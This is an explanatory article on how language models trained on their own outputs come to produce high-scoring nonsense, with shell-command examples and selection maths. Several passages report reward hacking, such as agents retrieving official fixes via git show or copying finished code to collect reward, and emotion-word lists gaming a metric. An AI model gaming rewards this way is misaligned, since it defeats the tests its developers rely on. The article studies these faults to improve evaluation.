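# Nonsense that scores well: degenerate outputs from language models trained on their own text

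## Language models trained on their own outputs

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train most language models on text that people wrote, but they can also train a model on text that it or an earlier version of it generated, which is called self-training. This reduces the need to collect text, because the model supplies its own training material. Developers often use an automatic score to separate good outputs from bad ones, but the score can be high for a degenerate output, one that fails its purpose in a way any competent reader would see.

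Suppose a user asks for a command that lists the files in a folder by date, newest first. On a Linux system `ls -t` does this. A self-trained model returns the following instead:

`ls -l -a -R -s -t -S -r`

An automatic scorer gives the command three points out of three. It gets one point for starting with the right program, `ls`, one for containing the option `-t` from the reference answer, and one for running without an error. The case and the scorer are invented, but the options are real. According to *Sorting the output*, a page of GNU's manual for `ls`, `-t` sorts by time with the newest first, `-S` sorts by size with the largest first, and `-r` reverses the sort order. The list therefore starts with the oldest file if `ls` sorts by time, or the smallest if it sorts by size, and both are wrong. The other options add clutter. For example, according to Debian's manual page, `-R` also lists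 every subdirectory and `-s` prints the disk space each file takes up. The plain `ls -t` would also have earned three points, so the score does not distinguish the two commands.

Overloaded commands like this one are one kind of high-scoring nonsense; commands that contradict themselves and assured prose without meaning are the others.

### The parts of a shell command

A shell is a program that reads commands as lines of text and runs them, and Bash is a widely used one. *NL2CMD* (Fu, Teng and colleagues, 2023), a work on translating English requests into Bash, divides a command into utility, flags and parameters. The utility is the program to run, flags change how it runs, and parameters, more often called arguments, are what it works on, such as a folder or a search string. In `ls -t /etc`, the utility is `ls`, the flag is `-t` and the argument is the folder `/etc`.

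Their example for compressing a folder, `tar -cjf FILE_NAME PATH`, is a little denser. Three flags share one hyphen, and the last, `-f`, takes the name of the file to write as its value. In the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, The Open Group (2013) calls flags "options", their values "option-arguments", and what follows at the end "operands".

POSIX manuals separate mutually exclusive flags with a vertical bar, so `[-d|-e]` permits one or the other. The results of using both are undefined unless the utility's description specifies them, for example by letting the later flag override the earlier one. A command that uses both may well run without an error message.

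When a command ends, it returns a number, called its exit status, to the shell. According to GNU's *Exit Status*, zero means that the command succeeded "for the shell's purposes" and any other number means that it failed, with 127 reserved for a command that the shell could not find. For `ls`, the manual text at manpagez lists 1 for minor problems, such as a subdirectory that `ls` could not open, and 2 for serious trouble, including an invalid option. The made-up command `ls --newest` would therefore fail with a 2, because no such flag exists, while the seven-flag command above ends with a 0 in any ordinary folder. A user can detect the invented flag from the exit status, but not whether the files were listed in the order they wanted.

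### Sampling, fine-tuning and perplexity

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given some text. In an example with a vocabulary cut down to four words, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real models assign probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

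Sampling means choosing the next word at random according to these probabilities. The program adds the chosen word to the text, computes new probabilities for the longer text and samples again, until it draws a marker that ends the output. Because the choices are random, one model can produce many different candidate answers to the same request, which is useful for self-training.

Always taking the most probable word makes text generic and repetitive. Sampling directly from the model's probabilities picks odd words often enough to spoil sentences, because each is rare but their probabilities add up. Developers balance these two problems with the temperature, a number by which the program divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, which has four candidates for the next word, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from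 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. Training text sampled at a low temperature is therefore less varied than the text the model could have produced.

Training uses the same probabilities. At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word is "all", which had a probability of 0.44, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the loss. Raising the probability to 0.60 would reduce it to 0.51. Pretraining does this over enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set, such as instructions paired with good responses.

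*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as the same exercise as pretraining, on less and better data. Whether the data are better depends on whoever assembles them. The loss has no term for truth, usefulness, or who wrote the text. If a fine-tuning set pairs the request to list files by date with the seven-flag command, training makes that command more probable, just as it would for `ls -t`.

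(The vocabulary is not uniform. Jurafsky and Martin use "self-training" for pretraining on human text, because each next word serves as its own label. In work on training loops the word means training on generated text.)

The same probabilities also yield perplexity, the standard quick measure of a language model. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives it as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a text W of N words:

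PP(W) = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in turn. The probability of the whole text is their product, 1/64. The inverse of that is 64, and its cube root is 4, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words.

A lower perplexity indicates a better model, provided that the text comes from a test set the developer kept apart from the training data. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* includes this condition in its definition of perplexity. Developers also use perplexity to filter text, keeping or discarding each text according to its perplexity under a model. If that same model generated the text, a low value shows only that the text was predictable to it.

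### Three common forms of the loop

Each pass through a self-training loop produces one generation of the model. The developer samples outputs from the current model, may select among them, and trains a model on the result. The new model is then used for the next pass. Common forms of the loop differ in whether and how they use a score.

**Training on all samples.** The simplest form of self-training uses all of the model's outputs without scoring them. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested this on two open OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They ran three rounds. In each round, they had the model continue opening snippets of 0, 3 or 64 tokens from the original training corpus to produce a billion tokens of new text, then continued pretraining the model on that text.

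*RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a die to illustrate what can happen when a language model is trained on its own outputs. Someone rolls a fair die ten times and then reweights it to match the rolls. If no 2 came up, which happens about one time in six, the reweighted die can never show a 2, and neither can any later die weighted to match its rolls.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model on its own samples, filtered by a score, as "generate-then-filter". The model generates several candidates for each task, a signal determines which ones are kept, and those become fine-tuning data for the next round. The signal varies between methods. STaR (2022) keeps reasoning that ends in the correct answer, while Constitutional AI (2022) selects for adherence to a set of principles. Other loops take a majority vote among the samples or use the model to judge its own work.

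Nakamura and colleagues also ran a filtered version, in which they generated three times as much text as they needed, sorted it into low, middle and high perplexity, and kept one third. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) compares four filters for models that write code: whether the code compiles, its perplexity, a quality score, and the model's own assessment of it.

A filter can only separate outputs that get different scores. As an invented example, suppose a model answers the file request from the opening case a hundred times, giving `ls -t` in fifty answers, the seven-flag command in ten and a command that fails in forty. A filter that demands full marks removes all forty failures. It keeps every `ls -t` and seven-flag answer because both kinds have the same score. The seven-flag command therefore rises from 10 percent of the answers to 17 percent, and there is still one of it for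 every five good answers.

**Reinforcement learning with the score as reward.** Here the developer does not build a new corpus from the best samples. The program scores a small batch of outputs and at once adjusts the weights, so that outputs with an above-average score become more probable and those with a below-average score less so. Low-scoring outputs thus have an effect too, where a filter would simply have dropped them. The reward can come from an answer key, but Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set out a version that needs none. For mathematics problems, each step of their method runs as follows:

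1. Take 16 problems and sample 32 solutions to each from the current model.
2. Group the solutions to each problem by their final answer, and treat the most common answer as the correct one.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the model once on these rewards, and go back to the first step with new problems.

If 20 of the 32 solutions agree, the average reward is 0.625. In the basic form of the calculation, each of the 20 then has a weight of +0.375 in the update, and each of the other 12 has a weight of −0.625. The calculation does not depend on whether the 20 solutions are right. The method relies on the observation that answers tend to be correct more often when a model's samples agree on them. The most common answer in step 2 is a pseudo-label, which is an answer that the model produced and that training then treats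 as correct. Filtered loops also use pseudo-labels when a majority vote decides what to keep.

Published studies of such loops report both improvement and decay, as Nakamura and colleagues note.

### Why developers use automatic scores

The simplest reason people don't read all the text that models generate for their own training is that there is too much of it. One machine with eight graphics processors took less than a day to generate the billion tokens for a single round of Nakamura and colleagues' experiment. Reading them would take one person about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work, assuming three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. Shafayat and colleagues' reinforcement-learning loop generates 512 solutions for every update.

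Expert labour is also expensive. Fu and colleagues report that the freelance engineers who built an earlier collection of English requests and Bash commands wrote about 50 pairs an hour, before cleaning. The finished collection holds a little over 9,000 pairs, which is a respectable size for a dataset but a tiny fraction of what a training loop processes.

Some tasks have no reference answer, and for others one reference is not enough. Shafayat and colleagues write about the first case, training models on problems that people cannot solve themselves. The second is routine with shell commands. Fu and colleagues point out that `grep -w foo bar` and `cat bar | grep -w foo` are both correct ways to search the file `bar` for the word `foo`. A scorer that has only one of them as its reference needs some way to handle the other.

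Jurafsky and Martin say the only way to know whether a change to a model really helps with a task is to put the model into the application and measure how much the application improves. They add that this is often very expensive, which creates demand for quick measures such as perplexity. A quick measure is always a substitute for something else, its target. In the file example, the target is a list with the newest file at the top, and the measure is a three-point score for the right program, the right flag and a clean exit. This score is a fidelity measure, an automatic score meant to show how faithfully an output matches a request, a reference or an original. Shafayat and colleagues make the same distinction about their own method when they call agreement with the majority only a "proxy" for correctness.

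How well a measure tracks its target depends on the outputs it is applied to. A developer who tested the three-point scorer on a few hundred commands written by experienced users would probably find few problems, because such users seldom type seven flags when one is enough. In a self-training loop, the model writes the commands, so human habits no longer keep such odd cases rare.

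## Three kinds of nonsense and how to tell them from other faults

Counting nonsense in a model's output requires definitions that two readers would apply the same way. In *Making the Most of your Model*, a thesis on text generation, Yoshida (2023) uses "degenerate" for outputs that are, for example, empty or repetitive. Such outputs can be highly probable. For some prompts, the most probable response from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, was empty.

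For commands, it is more useful to keep the wider sense of nonsense used so far, in which any competent reader would see that the output fails its purpose. The request sets that purpose, so readers can judge a command this way only if somebody could carry out the request, which isn't always the case. In *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025) checked all 224 pairs of requests and commands in InterCode, a test set for models that write Bash commands. In 57 of the pairs, the request described an impossible task or left out information that the task needed.

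A competent reader is someone who knows the utility or has its manual open. This reader sees the request and the output but not the score.

An ordinary wrong answer also fails, so failure alone doesn't make an output degenerate. If a user asks for the newest files first and a model answers with `ls -S`, the command lists the largest first instead. An experienced reader will notice the mistake, but the command is still an intelligible attempt, because the flag is there to sort the files. A degenerate output has parts with no role in any attempt at the task, because nobody asked for them, another part cancels them, or they mean nothing. A reader can therefore look for these parts by asking what each part of the output is for.

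### Flag spam

Flag spam is a command loaded with flags that the request did not call for or that do not exist. People often type a flag they don't need, so the definition requires a threshold. One workable test has three steps:

1. Write the shortest command that meets the request with the same utility.
2. Pair each flag in the model's command with a flag in the short command that does the same job. The flags left over, including any that do not exist, are surplus.
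3. Call the command flag spam if it has at least three surplus flags, if these outnumber the paired ones, and if they spoil the result.

Surplus flags spoil the result when they make the command fail, make it do the wrong thing, or bury the answer in output nobody requested. The number three is a convention, and another number would work as long as both readers use it.

For `ls -l -a -R -s -t -S -r`, the short command is `ls -t`. Only the `-t` in the long command matches it, so the other six flags are surplus. They also make the result wrong, because `ls` uses the last sort order given. `-S` therefore overrides `-t` and sorts by size, and `-r` reverses the list so that it starts with the smallest file.

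Deleting the flags one at a time to see which deletions matter would count `-t` as surplus, even though it is the one flag the user needed. In the long command, `-S` overrides `-t`, so deleting `-t` changes nothing.

The third step is meant to keep harmless redundancy from being classed as nonsense. The invented command `ls -t -t -t -t` has three surplus flags and one paired flag, but it is only clumsy, because it still lists the newest file first, as the user wanted. All three flags in `tar -cjf FILE_NAME PATH` help compress the folder, so none is surplus, even though the command looks crowded to a beginner.

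Westenfelder and colleagues give a milder case. For the request to print the disk usage of the current directory, their reference command is `du -s .` and a model might answer `du -d 0 -h`. The `-d 0` does the same thing as `-s`. The `-h` is surplus, but it only makes the size easier to read. Westenfelder and colleagues count the two commands as equivalent, and the test above gives the same result.

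"Flag spam" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Searches for the phrase lead to a different sense, in which a flag is a complaint. According to *What are flags*, from the question-and-answer platform Stack Internal, users flag a post to alert a moderator, and "spam" is the flag type for posts that exist only to promote something without disclosing the author's affiliation.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) documents similar behaviour outside the shell, in a model that names emotions in words of its own choosing and receives a reward when they match a reference. The metric ignored synonyms, so extra words were not penalised, and each one added another chance of a match. The model learned to write long answers full of emotion words, which were slower to produce and harder to read.

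The remedy was a penalty on length, and *AffectGPT-RL* proposes three versions. All of them equal 1 if the answer, with *n* words, is no longer than the reference, with *m* words. For longer answers they are 1/(*n* − *m* + 1), *m*/*n* and log *m*/log *n*. If the reference has three words and the answer twelve, the penalties are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.44, so the first is by far the harshest. Comparing the answer's length with the reference's resembles the first two steps of the test for flag spam, except that a program counts the words and doesn't check which were useful.

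### Contradictory commands

A contradictory command is a command, or a set of instructions, whose parts exclude or cancel one another. To apply the test, a reader names two parts and says how one excludes or cancels the other. If the reader can't name such a pair, the command doesn't count as contradictory. Readers who disagree can then argue about a specific pair.

Three invented commands show the main forms:

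- `ls -t -S` asks for two sort orders. The later one wins, so `-t` has no effect.
- `tar -c -x -f a.tar` asks `tar` to create an archive and to extract one. `tar` refuses and does neither.
- `mkdir out; rmdir out` creates a folder and immediately removes it. Both steps succeed and nothing remains.

A check of the exit status detects only the `tar` command. The other two end with a zero.

Each of the commands that run can make sense in some contexts. Many users define an alias, a shortcut that the shell expands into a longer command. If `ls` is an alias for `ls -t`, a user who types `ls -S` runs `ls -t -S` and wants the second flag to override the first. This doesn't explain why a model would write out both flags itself. Likewise, `mkdir out; rmdir out` is a sensible reply to someone who asks how to check whether they may create folders in a certain place, but it is contradictory as a reply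 to "make a folder called out". Readers therefore have to judge the pair against the request.

They also have to check what happens between the two parts. The line `cd /etc; ls; cd -` enters a folder, lists its files and returns to where it started. The last step undoes the first, but the user has already seen the list.

In prose, the pairs conflict less strictly. A generous reader could follow the seemingly contradictory instruction "Answer in one word and explain your reasoning at length" by giving a one-word verdict and then a long explanation. "Answer in one word only, and explain your reasoning at length" rules out that reading. Instructions like the second matter when a model writes both its own practice tasks and the answers, because no answer can satisfy them.

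A command can belong to more than one kind. The seven-flag `ls` command is flag spam and also contains a contradictory pair, `-t` and `-S`. Readers can record both kinds, since forcing them to choose one has no benefit.

### Confident gibberish

Confident gibberish is text in an assured, fluent register from which no usable meaning can be recovered. Suppose a user asks how `ls -t` decides the order of the files, and a model gives this invented answer:

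"The -t option normalises each file's temporal gradient against the directory's sort horizon, which ensures that recency resolves before order."

The sentence is grammatical and its vocabulary roughly fits the subject. But files have no temporal gradient and directories have no sort horizon, and a user who believed the sentence would not know what to expect from the command.

To test such a text, two readers who know the subject separately restate it without its technical terms. Each also names one thing that would be different if the text were false. If neither can do this, the text is confident gibberish. If their restatements are unrelated, it probably is too, because each reader has supplied a meaning that the text lacks.

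Factual hallucination, a false claim that a model presents as true, is a different fault from nonsense. "The -t option puts the oldest file first" is wrong, but anyone can restate it and check it against a folder. Users understand the answer and may act on it. An invented flag such as `--newest` is also a hallucination, but a command with just one invented flag is not flag spam.

The second half of the test identifies statements that are empty rather than garbled. "The -t option arranges the files according to their arrangement" is easy to restate, but a reader can't say what would be different if it were false, because it is true by definition.

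Terse expert notation is the opposite case:

`awk 'NR==FNR{a[$1];next} $1 in a' x y`

This looks worse to a newcomer than the sentence about temporal gradients, but an experienced user can restate it: print the lines of file `y` whose first word is also the first word of some line in file `x`. The test gives wrong results if the people who apply it don't know the field. For a specialised subject, finding two suitable readers may be the most expensive part of the test.

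### Two published definitions of gibberish

Researchers who need to judge thousands of outputs usually use another language model, called a judge, with a prompt that defines what it should look for. Two such prompts from 2026 define gibberish differently.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Some unlearning methods damage the model's answers. After one of them, the model answered a question about the letters in "Challenger" with "in the" followed by "Answer" over and over. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) studies models that listen and speak at the same time. In one conversation, the model spoke sensibly at first, repeated a phrase about going back to normal life after six minutes, and fell silent after nine. At thirteen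 minutes it produced "core offensive of the core the good blue of the event seven".

Both prompts tell the judge to ignore whether the text is true. The table applies their wording to five sorts of output.

| Output | Peleg and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Word salad | Gibberish | Gibberish |
| An understandable phrase in an endless loop | Gibberish | Not gibberish |
| A good answer that trails off into garbled words | Gibberish | Gibberish only if the text is largely uninterpretable |
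| A clear but false statement | Not gibberish | Not gibberish |
| The sentence about temporal gradients | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row matters most for confident gibberish, which both prompts are less able to catch as its vocabulary becomes more plausible. Peleg and colleagues tell their judge that technical terms do not count as gibberish even when the model uses them incorrectly. A judge that follows this rule could well pass the sentence about temporal gradients as misused jargon. Their examples of gibberish do include "Purple Monday calculates the refusal of seventeen", which is also grammatical and meaningless, but its words plainly don't belong together, while "temporal", "sort" and "recency" do. The phrase "nonsensical word composition" in Kim and colleagues' prompt might cover the sentence about temporal gradients, but only if the judge finds the text largely uninterpretable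 as English.

Both groups compared their judge with people. Peleg and colleagues recruited 14 participants and found that the judge and the participants differed on only 4 of 278 answers. Kim and colleagues had eight listeners rate 40 one-minute clips, and the judge agreed with the majority on 36. Most listeners called the other four gibberish and the judge did not, but the listeners had the audio while the judge had only a transcript.

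These good results concern obvious breakdowns of language. Peleg and colleagues told their participants to answer yes if a text was "impossible to follow as language" and no if it was readable, even if wrong. High agreement therefore shows that the judge and the humans applied the same narrow definition, but it is weak evidence that they would agree about fluent text that has no meaning.

The narrowness helps because people agree much more easily on a specific question about one fault than on a general question about quality. On the gibberish answers that went to three participants each, all three agreed 95.9 percent of the time. When Peleg and colleagues asked people which of two answers was better overall, participants were unanimous on only 54.1 percent of the comparable questions. The higher agreement on specific questions is a reason to test for each kind of nonsense separately.

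### Loops, private codes and gamed scores

A repetition loop is degenerate on any reasonable definition, including Yoshida's, but it need not be confident gibberish. A reader can restate a looping phrase perfectly well. The trouble is that the text doesn't move on, and a program can detect this without any judgement about meaning. Kim and colleagues leave loops out of their gibberish prompt because they count them separately, with this formula:

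repetition = 1 − (distinct four-word sequences ÷ all four-word sequences)

They score each stretch of 32 words by the share of its 29 overlapping four-word sequences that repeat earlier ones. If 9 of the 29 are repeats, the score is 9/29, or 0.31. This is just above their threshold of 0.30, at which a phrase typically occurs three times in the stretch. They also require two such stretches in a row, so that a speaker who repeats a phrase once for emphasis isn't flagged.

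A text may also look meaningless to people but carry information that another model can use, as a private code would. Human readers applying the restatement test would call it gibberish, which is fair if a user has to read it. But failing the test does not mean that the text contains no information, and this matters when a score depends on a model reconstructing the original.

Gaming a score is a fault in how a model produced an output, and the output itself can be fine. *Maco-RL* (2026), a work on training software agents, reports that models looked for existing solutions in their working environment to collect the reward. On one task, a model used the command `git show` to retrieve the official fix from the project's version history, then changed the code to match. On another, a model copied a finished implementation out of a build folder. A reader who saw only the resulting code would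 probably find nothing wrong with it, so recognising the gaming requires looking at the record of what the model did. The leaked history and spare copies were then removed, and the test files were protected from tampering.

An output can also be both gaming and nonsense. *AffectGPT-RL* calls its overlong lists of emotion words reward hacking, the usual term for exploiting flaws in a reward. A reader can see that such a list is overloaded without knowing how the reward works, but can't tell from the list alone whether the model "meant" to exploit anything. The tests for the three kinds therefore don't consider intention.

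### What studies of Bash commands have found

Ordinary errors in model-written commands are much better documented than nonsense. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021), a report on a contest in translating English into Bash, describes a request that needed `cp`, the copying utility, with the flag `-R`. The models chose `cp` but left out the flag, so the task would not succeed. Adding the flag repairs the command, and every other part already serves the task. The models also tended to use `find` for jobs that simpler utilities do easily, because `find` dominated the training data. The resulting command can be roundabout, but it isn't degenerate as long as it does the job.

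Westenfelder and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT families and identified three faults:

- Incorrect output format: the answer contains more than the command, such as an explanation or text formatting.
- Incorrect utility: the program that the model chose cannot accomplish the task.
- Syntactically incorrect command: the answer is not valid Bash.

The seven-flag `ls` command has none of these faults. It contains no extra text, `ls` can list files by date, and the syntax is valid. The list doesn't cover flag spam or contradictory commands. Even `tar -c -x -f a.tar` is valid Bash, because the shell runs it and the error comes from `tar`. The list covers confident gibberish only partly. A meaningless explanation next to a good command would count as a format fault, but so would a helpful one.

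Output format was the biggest problem for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder with 3 billion parameters at first translated 26 percent of the test requests into correct commands. With a different prompt and a small program that extracted the command from the surrounding text, it reached 58 percent. The same changes made almost no difference for GPT-4o, the best model in the comparison.

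A measurement by Westenfelder and colleagues may explain why the list has no category for flags. They fed correct commands to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and looked at the probability of each token. The first token, the utility, was on average about ten thousand times less probable than the tokens after it. They concluded that a model that gets the utility right will most likely get the flags right too.

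This is reasonable for missing or mistaken flags. It is weaker evidence about surplus ones, because the measurement covers only the tokens of the correct command and not what the model would go on to write after it. Their own most striking example is a failure of just this sort. They asked the same Llama model to remove all empty folders below `/system/temp`. The correct command was:

`find /system/temp -type d -empty -delete`

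The model wrote:

`find /system/temp -type d -empty -delete -print; rm -f /dev/null 2>&1`

Everything up to `-delete` is right. The `-print` is unnecessary but harmless, since it only displays the names of the deleted folders. The second command deletes `/dev/null`, a special file that Linux programs use to discard unwanted output. This command may be a garbled version of `2>/dev/null`, a common ending that hides error messages. The deletion corrupted the isolated test system, and Westenfelder and colleagues warn that it could have done the same to a user's machine.

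This is the closest documented case to flag spam, but it doesn't quite meet the test. The `find` command has one unnecessary flag, not three, and the damage comes from an extra command. The output is still degenerate, because no reader could say how deleting `/dev/null` helps fulfill the request. Commands can evidently be nonsense in ways that the three kinds don't cover.

*LLMs as Hackers* (2023) reports a similar but less precise finding. A small Llama 3 model wrote valid-looking shell commands that were convoluted and whose purpose was hard to make out.

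None of these studies trained a model on its own commands. Fu and colleagues came closest to a command generator feeding a training loop. They extracted each utility's flags from the Bash manual pages, generated new commands from them, and trained a second model to describe the commands in English. Manual pages show which flags a utility accepts, which helps to produce commands that run, but they don't show which combinations a person would have a reason to type. A generator like this could therefore produce flag spam without any self-training. Fu and colleagues warn that a wrong translation can delete important files, but that warning is about ordinary errors. No known published account describes a self-trained command generator producing any of the three kinds of nonsense, and how often they occur in such a loop is unknown.

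## How repeated self-training makes nonsense more common

Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers to the file request are nonsense, and after ten rounds of self-training 40 percent are. Two processes, drift and selection, could have caused the rise. Drift is change that comes from training the next model on a sample of the current model's outputs, with no scoring involved. Selection is change that comes from keeping or rewarding outputs based on their scores. A developer needs to know which is happening, because a better scoring method can end selection for nonsense but has no effect on drift.

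In its simplest form, drift neither raises nor lowers the share of nonsense on average. If nonsense makes up 1 percent of a model's answers, it makes up 1 percent of a random sample on average, though any particular sample may contain more or less. Selecting answers by score can raise or lower that share, depending on how well nonsense scores compared with the other answers.

### The argument from selection

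The argument that selection makes nonsense more common has four premises:

1. Some nonsense scores higher than ordinary sensible outputs.
2. The model sometimes produces this nonsense.
3. The score decides which outputs the next model learns from.
4. Nothing outside the loop corrects the result.

If all four are true, nonsense gains ground in every round. But each of them can fail.

Selecting outputs with a flawed score can improve a model at first and later make it worse. A lemma in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that when a false reward decides which outputs to keep, the effect on the average true reward depends on the covariance of the two rewards, which is positive if they tend to rise together. Few people would adopt a score without checking that good outputs usually get more points than bad ones, so the covariance is probably positive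 at the start. But the covariance is calculated over all the outputs, and it can be positive only because the score removes obvious failures. Once those are gone, it can turn negative, and further selection would then lower the average true reward.

The model may also never produce the nonsense. People seldom type seven flags, so a model trained on their commands might do so once in a billion answers, and a filter can't keep an answer that never appears. This is a good reason to expect no trouble from very strange outputs, but a model can reach flag spam in small steps. If a command with one surplus flag scores well, training makes surplus flags more probable, and commands with two or three may start to appear.

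Even when a self-training loop uses a score, the score may not be what changes the model. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models a known fault, trained them further on their own outputs, and measured the fault before and after. In one test, the fault was reward hacking, and the models were trained on the best of *k* candidate answers, with *k* between 1 and 16. When *k* was 1, the score could not affect which answer was used, but reward hacking still fell by 17 percentage points with one scoring method and 22 with another. Larger values of *k* generally did no better.

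Few developers run a closed loop for long, and most mix in text that people wrote. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that this reduces the damage from self-training for many simple classes of model. Those proofs mostly concern drift. For selection, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a weaker result in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. If a fixed share of every round's data comes from a reference source, the model stays within a bounded distance of the best achievable model. Outside data can therefore limit the effects of selection, but it doesn't cancel them, because the model's average score still rises above its starting level.

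### The growth rule

A simple calculation shows how fast selection can work. Suppose every output *y* has a fixed score *s*(*y*) between 0 and 1, the developer keeps each output with a probability equal to its score, and the next model reproduces the frequencies of the kept outputs exactly. Let pₜ(y) be the probability that the model gives output *y* after *t* rounds. A share pₜ(y) × s(y) of all outputs is then *y* and survives the filter. Dividing by the total share that survives, which is the average score, gives the next model:

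pₜ₊₁(y) = pₜ(y) × s(y) ÷ (average score in round t)

Outputs with above-average scores become more common and the rest become rarer. Each further round multiplies by *s*(*y*) again, while the average is the same for every output. After *t* rounds, therefore:

pₜ(y) is proportional to p₀(y) × s(y)ᵗ

Ferbach and colleagues derived the same rule from a model of people choosing images. The image generator Midjourney, for example, shows a user four versions of a picture, and the user picks one to enlarge. In their model, the user chooses among *K* versions, and the chance of picking version *x* is proportional to e^r(x), where *r* measures how much people like it. As *K* grows, retraining on the chosen images approaches the rule above, with e^r(x) as the score.

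In a hypothetical example, 1 percent of a model's answers are nonsense but score 0.9, 80 percent are sensible and score 0.6, and the other 19 percent fail and score 0.

| Round | Nonsense | Sensible | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 80.0% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 8.7% | 91.3% | 0.63 |
| 10 | 41.9% | 58.1% | 0.73 |
| 11 | 52.0% | 48.0% | 0.76 |
| 15 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.85 |
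| 20 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 0.89 |

Sense starts out 80 times as common as nonsense, but the ratio of nonsense to sense grows by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, in each round. Nonsense becomes more common than sense in round 11, since 1.5¹⁰ is about 58 and 1.5¹¹ is about 86.

The first round improves the model: the failures disappear, and sensible answers rise from 80 to 98 percent. After that the model gets steadily worse, even though the average score rises in every round. Ferbach and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the average score always rises, and that it rises more when the scores in a round vary more. A developer who judges progress by the average score would therefore have no reason to stop after the first round.

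Starting out rare delays nonsense surprisingly little. If it starts at 0.01 percent instead of 1 percent, it overtakes sensible text in round 23, so making it a hundred times rarer only about doubles the time. Narrowing the gap in scores delays it more. If nonsense scores 0.65 instead of 0.9, it overtakes sensible text in round 55.

A degenerate output never overtakes a sensible one if both get the same score. In the opening case, the seven-flag `ls` command and `ls -t` both got full marks, so selection would favour the longer command only if it scored higher.

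How fast nonsense spreads also depends on how the loop selects answers. Many loops keep only the highest-scoring of several candidates. If the model in the table samples 32 answers, there is a 27.5 percent chance that at least one is nonsense, which is then selected because it scores highest. The share of nonsense therefore rises from 1 to 27.5 percent in one round and to more than 99.9 percent in the next. It grows much more slowly if the loop picks between two candidates with chances proportional to their scores. While nonsense is rare, its share then grows by a factor of only about 1.2 a round.

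Now suppose the failures are already gone and part of each round's training set consists of sensible commands written by people. If the human share is above one third, nonsense dies out, because its advantage of 1.5 no longer makes up for the smaller share of generated data. If the human share is one tenth, nonsense spreads until it reaches 70 percent.

### What the rule leaves out

A real training set is finite, so it can miss rare outputs. If 1 percent of a model's answers to a request are nonsense and it answers 50 times, there is a 60 percent chance that none of the 50 is nonsense. Exact refitting would then eliminate the nonsense permanently, like the missing 2 on the reweighted die, before selection could make it more common.

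Real models also generalise. The rule treats every output as a separate item with its own probability, but training a language model on one overloaded command changes the probability of many similar commands. The model can therefore produce nonsense that no earlier generation produced, whereas the rule only redistributes probability among existing outputs. Generalisation could also reduce nonsense, if training on many plain commands made the model less likely to overload any command.

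Another omission is which model each round starts from. If the next model reproduced its training data exactly, fine-tuning the latest model would give the same result as fine-tuning the original. In experiments, the choice can matter a great deal.

### Models trained on everything they write

The best-known work on drift is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024). They used "model collapse" for the damage to models that learn indiscriminately from generated text, in which the tails of the original distribution disappear. The tails are the rare outputs, such as unusual words and uncommon facts. They found this effect in language models and two simpler kinds of generative model.

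Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, worked out the mathematics for simple statistical models. Standard fitting makes a model's averages equal to those of its training sample, so the expected averages in the next round are the same as the current ones. Nothing corrects random changes, so the model drifts until all its samples are alike, a state it can't leave. For a die, or any model with a separate probability for each outcome, an outcome's chance of eventually becoming the only one equals its initial probability. Nonsense that starts at 1 percent of the output would have a 1 percent chance of becoming the only output and a 99 percent chance of vanishing.

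This random drift is slow because the number of rounds it takes grows with the sample size. A loop that draws thousands of texts per round should change little in ten rounds. If it changes quickly, the developer's sampling method is the more likely cause. Sampling at a temperature below 1, or discarding improbable words, distorts each training set relative to what the model would otherwise write, and the distortion builds up over the rounds.

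Herel and Mikolov (2024) describe an extreme case in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*. They had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write one passage at a time and immediately updated it on each passage. At iteration 50 it still wrote readable, rambling prose. At iteration 100 it kept repeating that the "final" release was the "right time", and by iteration 133 it had collapsed entirely. Its loss on its own text fell almost to zero, while its loss on a set of Wikipedia articles rose. Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, collapsed sooner.

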